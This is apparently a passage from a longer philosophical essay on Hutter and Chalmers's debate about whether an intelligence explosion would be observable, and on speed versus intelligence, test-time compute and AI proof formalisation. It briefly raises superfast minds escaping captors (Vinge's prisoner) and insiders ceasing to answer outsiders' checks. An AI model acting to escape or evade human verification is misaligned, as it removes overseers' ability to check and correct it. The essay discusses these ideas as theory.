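The society could instead use the extra computing power to add more minds at the same speed, which is Chalmers's population explosion. Hutter argues that each mind's intelligence then stays bounded, because its share of the computing power is bounded. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, if it counts as a single organism. Larger societies produce more inventions per year, and an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But it isn't obvious that intelligence keeps rising as the colony grows without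 limit, and Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to get more intelligent as more individuals take part.

An insider would notice a change in this case, because her own speed hasn't changed. If the society starts inventing things ten times as fast, she sees inventions arrive ten times as fast, though she might call this progress rather than intelligence.

Hutter concludes that individual insiders will not experience an intelligence explosion even if one occurs, and that outsiders may see intelligence increase up to a point before they lose track of it. A speed explosion, in his wide sense, is certain in this scenario because it is assumed from the start.

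The conclusion about insiders is too general. Hutter admits that a virtual society would in practice mix faster and slower minds, and more and less intelligent ones. He says this complicates the analysis but doesn't change the result that an explosion might be unobservable. But the mixture would let insiders compare themselves with each other. Hutter later mentions that fast minds would experience slower social progress than slow minds in the same society. A slow mind would know that others were speeding up, and a mind of fixed intelligence might notice its neighbours solving problems that it couldn't.

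### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers replied in 2012 that he was somewhat more inclined to think an explosion would be visible. Even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and an outward one might involve at least a brief period of interaction with outsiders, "or alternatively, sudden death". His 2010 paper gives a reason to expect outside effects. A virtual world that let nothing out would be useless to its builders, and merely observing a virtual world lets information out.

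Chalmers expected the speed-up to be uneven for the insiders, because their world would probably contain some processes that hadn't accelerated. The factories in Hutter's own scenario could be an example. If a chip plant needs six months for each generation whatever the insiders do, then at 1,024 times human speed they wait 512 of their own years for the next delivery, and can tell that something has changed without seeing the outside world. They would miss the speed-up only if everything they depend on accelerated with them, including the machinery in the real world.

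Chalmers also argued that new algorithms would probably lead to qualitative differences that insiders could notice even during a speed explosion. They could, for example, compare old diaries with new ones. After a uniform speed-up, a problem that used to take a year of their time would still take a year, but if better algorithms had made them more intelligent, it might take an afternoon. The change they would miss is therefore purely one of speed, which Chalmers stipulates is not an increase in intelligence.

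Chalmers concedes that outsiders are unlikely to observe the entire process and that insiders might not detect a perfectly uniform speed explosion. Hutter allows that outsiders would see the early part, so the two disagree mostly about how much of the process people would see.

### Would it look like noise?

Hutter has another argument that outsiders would lose track of the society, based on data compression. The insiders have good reasons to compress their data, since compression saves memory and brings out regularities. But maximally compressed data look like random noise, so a society of increasing intelligence would perhaps look more and more like noise from outside.

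The mathematical premise is correct. Compression works by finding a pattern and replacing it with something shorter. If the compressed file still had a pattern in it, one could shorten it again, so a file that nobody could shorten any further has no patterns left. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the amount of information that a channel carries is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the ith possible message. With no other constraints, S is largest when all messages are equally likely, like the numbers on a fair die. Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, derive a similar result for light and radio. For a given amount of energy, the transmission that carries the most information has the same spectrum as black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal hot object.

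Both results concern a receiver who doesn't know the code, since anyone who does can read the message. If the outsiders recorded the whole virtual society, they would have the code too, because the insiders need decoders to use their own data and those decoders run on the same computer. The outsiders might still never find the decoder or understand its output, but only because the insiders' affairs were too complicated, and the compression argument wouldn't add much to that explanation.

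A society also does more than store and send messages. Programs usually have to unpack data before they can work on them, and compression takes computing time that the insiders might prefer to use for something else. If the hardware makes errors, the insiders will want redundancy in their data to correct those errors. Lachmann and colleagues assume that messages arrive without errors, and they describe their argument as a thought experiment that doesn't show how to reach the limit.

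Even radiation that perfectly imitates a natural source might be recognizable as artificial. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017), a study of how extraterrestrials might send signals, notes that almost no natural light source is a perfect black body. Among 789,593 stars in one survey, only 17 resembled one to within about 1%. A perfect black-body spectrum would be extraordinary evidence of an artificial source, unless it came from a black hole or a very young star. Hutter's outsiders have an easier task because they already know they are looking at a computer.

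Hutter adds that too much information can amount to none. A library that holds every possible book, as in Borges's story "The Library of Babel", has zero information content, because the phrase "every possible book" describes it completely. This would apply to a society that produced everything, but not to one that wrote only the books worth reading, because its choices would carry information.

### Checking the answers

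Outsiders who can't follow the insiders' thinking might still be able to check its results. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be very hard, but multiplying them to confirm the answer is easy. A short program can check a formal proof line by line, however the prover found it. In Hutter's scenario the insiders' designs also have to work in real factories, so outsiders can measure the effects of at least this part of their output, for example by timing the new computers.

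Such tests could help to separate speed from intelligence. Suppose problems of a certain kind took the insiders a year at the start. At 1,024 times the speed, the same thinking takes about eight and a half hours. If answers to new problems of that kind arrive after one hour, speed alone doesn't explain the improvement. The remaining factor of eight or nine could come from better thinking, but it could also come from more minds or from earlier work on similar problems. To rule those out, the outsiders would need to know how much computing went into each answer, which they could estimate only roughly from power readings.

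The tests also have a limit, though they could show that intelligence had risen a long way. A mouse could confirm that a human can open a jar of food, but it couldn't test the human on calculus. Once the insiders had solved every problem whose answer humans could check, they might become a thousand times more intelligent without scoring any higher. They might also stop answering the questions.

### An explosion that nobody observed

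Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if all these sources of evidence eventually run out. He compares this to the puzzle of whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it.

The puzzle about the tree depends on two meanings of "sound", vibrations in the air and the experience of hearing them. Hutter's definition of an intelligence explosion has no such ambiguity, because it doesn't mention observers. If intelligence rises fast enough and far enough, an explosion has occurred, whether or not anyone could tell. His definition of a singularity is stricter, because it requires an *observable* quantity to become infinite, but a quantity can be observable without anyone observing it. For example, the insiders' intelligence might be too high for a human to recognise but obvious to a more capable observer with the same recordings.

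Even a follower of Leibniz can accept that the insiders in Hutter's virtual world sped up without noticing, because the uniform speed-up affects only that world and clocks outside keep their old rate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time* explains, Leibniz held that indistinguishable things are identical, and he denied that time exists independently of events. On that view, it makes little sense to suppose that every process in the universe suddenly ran twice as fast, but Hutter's scenario doesn't require this.

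There can also be evidence for an event that nobody could observe. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in *Time Without Change* (1969) that people could have reason to believe that everything in their world had stopped for a while. He imagined a world of three regions, each of which freezes at regular intervals while people in the other regions watch. If the regions freeze every two, three and five years, for example, all three should freeze together every thirty years. Nobody could see that happen, but the inhabitants would have good reason to believe it did.

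The outsiders could reason similarly. If each new generation of machines had solved harder problems until humans could not check any harder ones, and the machines were still changing, the outsiders would have some reason to think the machines' intelligence was still rising. Their evidence would be weaker than that of Shoemaker's inhabitants, because diminishing returns might have set in soon after the tests stopped being useful. They would also need to know what they were extrapolating, and Hutter thought that clarifying what intelligence is might be the only way to make progress on his question.

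## Whether enough speed amounts to greater intelligence

Chalmers stipulated that faster thinking alone is not greater intelligence. Hutter found speed and intelligence harder to separate. He asked what happens when an agent (anything that observes and acts), its environment, or both run faster.

Suppose an agent gets one observation a second and has time for 100 steps of thought about it. Then something speeds up tenfold:

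| What runs ten times faster | Steps of thought per observation | Observations per second, outside clock | Observations per second, agent's own clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent and environment | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Agent only | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Environment only | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If an agent and its environment speed up together, the agent makes the same decisions sooner, and without an outside clock nothing has changed. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. If only the environment speeds up, it supplies more information per step of thought, which helps as long as the agent can still process it. For example, someone with slow colleagues would get more done if those colleagues answered sooner.

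Whether an agent sped up tenfold has become more intelligent depends on whether time is measured by an outside clock or by the agent's own. By an outside clock, its decisions have improved and nothing has got worse. By its own clock, it thinks no faster than before, but the world has slowed down and news arrives a tenth as often, so its decisions are better reasoned but less informed. Exams are ambiguous in the same way, since a student who works twice as fast as another, and equally well, gets a higher mark only if the slower student runs out of time.

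Hutter found a similar puzzle in software. Suppose two programs always give the same output for the same input, but one is faster. If faster hardware doesn't make a mind more intelligent, it is hard to see why a faster program would. Yet many recent efficiency gains in AI software only produce the same outputs faster.

### The dog and the Manhattan Project

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be something more. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running on an extremely fast computer and asked whether living through a thousand years would give it any human insight. He evidently thought not, though he added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

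Vinge thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors, so that one week for them is about 19,000 years for him. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

Yudkowsky argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that faster minds, larger minds, more numerous minds and better-designed minds all scale differently. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human does in one. Nor can it do in 100 years what a human does in 95, although by his figure the two share 95% of their genetic material.

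Comparing humans with chimpanzees mixes individual intelligence with culture, a problem Yudkowsky (2013) discussed at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Humans vastly outnumber chimpanzees and pass on what they learn, and a human who grew up without language or teachers wouldn't reach the Moon either. Yudkowsky considered the reply that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. That seems right, but it hasn't been tested.

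Chalmers's example on the other side starts from more capable minds. He imagined a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and placed it many levels above us, at least as far as a human is above a dog. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of several hundred emulated geniuses would reach that pace after a little over 27 doublings of speed, without anyone becoming more intelligent. This comparison somewhat overstates what speed can do. The team could finish the design in a second but would still have to wait for plants to be built and to produce uranium and plutonium, which took up much of the real project's time.

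In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed such minds as "speed superintelligences", which can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He distinguished them from "collective" superintelligences, made of many smaller minds, and "quality" superintelligences, which are at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He also argued that any of the three could eventually build the others, which would mean that a speed superintelligence could lead to a quality superintelligence.

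The examples of the dog and the Manhattan Project are compatible. The physicists could already take every step the work required, and speed would let them take more steps. But the steps a dog can take don't seem to lead to physics, however many it takes. The disagreement is about whether some problems are as far beyond humans as physics is beyond dogs.

Yudkowsky discusses a "General Intelligence Theorem" from a novel by Greg Egan, according to which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. The idea has some support from computer science, since a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program by hand, including a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann. Yudkowsky replies that people who can't understand linear algebra still wouldn't understand it after simulating him, because nothing in their own brains would represent it.

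A fast enough clerk with the right program could produce von Neumann's answers by simulating his brain. Hutter cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a clerk doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought, and fifty doublings of the clerk's speed would reduce this to less than a second. But somebody would have to supply the program, because speed helps to run a better mind, and may help to search for one, but doesn't provide its design.

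In his 2012 reply, Chalmers agreed with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw. He suggested that we can perhaps distinguish improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms reasonably well, and then stipulate which of them count as increases in intelligence. This works for emulated brains, where speeding up the chip is plainly different from rewiring the mind, but less well for Hutter's two programs, where the better algorithm improves only speed.

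### A measure without a clock

Hutter already had a definition of intelligence that he thought could do better. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the rewards never add up to more than 1. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, the agent's universal intelligence is

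Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better, since it learns simple patterns in almost any environment.

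AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers all the environments that fit what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer can run it, because no program can compute K in every case.

The preference for simple environments is controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits just as well and gives 58. This shows that people use the razor, but not that an environment's weight should halve with each additional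 bit of complexity. Changing the programming language used to measure K can also change how two agents rank.

On this measure, Hutter's two programs are equally intelligent, because Υ depends only on what an agent does and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the definition. They argued that if limits on resources are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, so the definition needn't include them. They also argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

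Most real environments, however, keep changing while an agent decides what to do. A driver who takes a minute to decide to brake will brake too late. If the environment ran on its own clock and silence counted as one of the agent's possible actions, the two programs would behave differently, and the faster one would usually score higher. So Υ separates speed from intelligence only because its environments pause until the agent acts.

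### Games with a ceiling

Since no agent can beat AIXI, intelligence as Υ measures it has an upper limit. Hutter illustrated this with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. A perfect player never loses, and many children learn to play perfectly. Nobody can do better than that by being faster or smarter, so a speed explosion in that world would only make perfect players reach a draw sooner.

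Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. The program is short, but no existing computer is nearly fast enough to finish the search. In a chess world, the same simple program would play better on faster computers until it played perfectly, unlike the dog in Vinge's example, whose mind would not gain human insight by running faster.

Hutter also uses chess to show that changing the scale can make a bounded score go to infinity. Let a perfect program have intelligence I = 1, and suppose that at each time t before 1 the best available program has I = t. The score then rises steadily to its maximum at time 1, without any explosion. If we measure intelligence by 1/(1 − I) instead, 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score goes to infinity at time 1. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but probably not a real intelligence explosion.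 He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program whose I rises by 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

That depends on what the score measures. If I is the chance of getting one step right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps until the first mistake, which matters a great deal in a long project. If a project has 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. Hutter similarly suggests that in a society of near-perfect agents, a minute advantage might decide who survives. He doubts that humans are close to the ceiling, though he can't rule it out.

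### What extra thinking time buys

Most real programs fall between the fast dog, which extra speed does not make smarter, and the chess search, which is certain to reach perfect play with enough speed. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms give better results with more computing, but that in realistic settings, especially those involving learning, they level off below the best possible performance. People can measure how much a given program gains from extra time.

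In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson matched versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Each extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points over much of the range, and less at the greatest depths. It also multiplied the search time by about five or six, so doubling the time added about 80 rating points. A player with an 80-point rating advantage wins about 61% of the available game points. If the rate held for ten doublings, the faster of two copies would win 99%. In practice the gains shrink, because strong engines approach perfect play and more of their games end in draws.

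In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained networks to play Hex on small boards and varied how long they searched before each move. A network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. So over the range he tested, someone who saw only the moves couldn't tell a well-trained player from a less trained one with more time to think.

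Language models can also reason for longer by writing out more steps before they answer. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues took a fixed model and added the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The number of problems it solved, out of 30 competition problems, rose from 15 to 17 and levelled off after about six extensions. Sometimes the model only repeated itself. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema and colleagues, describes tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, such as simple counting questions with irrelevant details added.

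Extra computing can be used to make more attempts at a problem instead of longer ones. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. More than seven doublings of computing added about 12 points, though this roughly halved the failures. The extra computing went into about a thousand attempts at each puzzle instead of six, which is more like enlarging a population than speeding up a mind.

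Giving a weaker model more time doesn't always let it catch up with a better one. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort on FrontierCode, a test of realistic programming. On the hardest tasks, with both models at a very high effort setting, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. But effort settings cover a range far smaller than a thousandfold, and a better model may use more computing for each word it writes.

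These results partly support the argument that, on most interesting tasks, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing. Yudkowsky described this argument in 2013 and opposed it with evidence from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and von Neumann did not need a brain twice the average size. The two findings are compatible, because the evolutionary evidence is about better designs, while the flattening in these results is about giving the same design more time.

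### Proofs in days

Faster thinking should help most in fields where researchers don't have to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky's example was theoretical mathematics, which he contrasted with particle physics, where researchers queue for accelerators. In 2026 AI systems wrote computer-checked versions of existing mathematical proofs and also solved open problems in mathematics.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of his proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

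The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need roughly 57 years to say as much. If there were fifty agents, each wrote nearly forty times as fast as a person speaks, so the number of agents contributed about as much as their speed. Speed and numbers were not enough without organisation. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so they could see what to try next.

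The work also took some ability. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. On the fifth day, an agent that was stuck on a step found a different, algebraic approach to it. The agents' plan that morning allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, and they finished it that evening. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

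The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument for one of the component theorems and had to use a different argument.

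Speed is unusually valuable when a computer can check each step. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has practically no chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If the proof checker Lean rejects every wrong step and the agent can try again, with the same chance of success each time, it completes all 1,000 steps in about 1,100 attempts. The agent is no more reliable at any single step, but with a checker and enough time it can complete a project that would otherwise need a far more reliable agent. This works only if somebody can break the project into steps that the agent has a fair chance of getting right. A known proof provides most of that breakdown.

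Nobody had such a plan for the open problems. Anthropic itself contrasts its work on Fermat with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers with proofs from Axiom's system, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In November OpenAI released a solution to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The problem concerns linear programming, finding the best plan under constraints such as a budget or limited materials. The new algorithm is efficient, and its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

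Specialists had looked for such an algorithm for decades, so finding it may show greater ability. But a very fast mathematician of ordinary talent might also have found it after trying a million approaches, and the proof would look the same. It would help to know how much computing went into failed attempts, and how that compares with the hours people had spent on the problem. A more direct test would be to give an older model the same problem and a thousand times the computing. If it succeeded, speed and numbers could account for the result. If it kept repeating the same few ideas, the extra speed would not have been enough, as with Vinge's dog.
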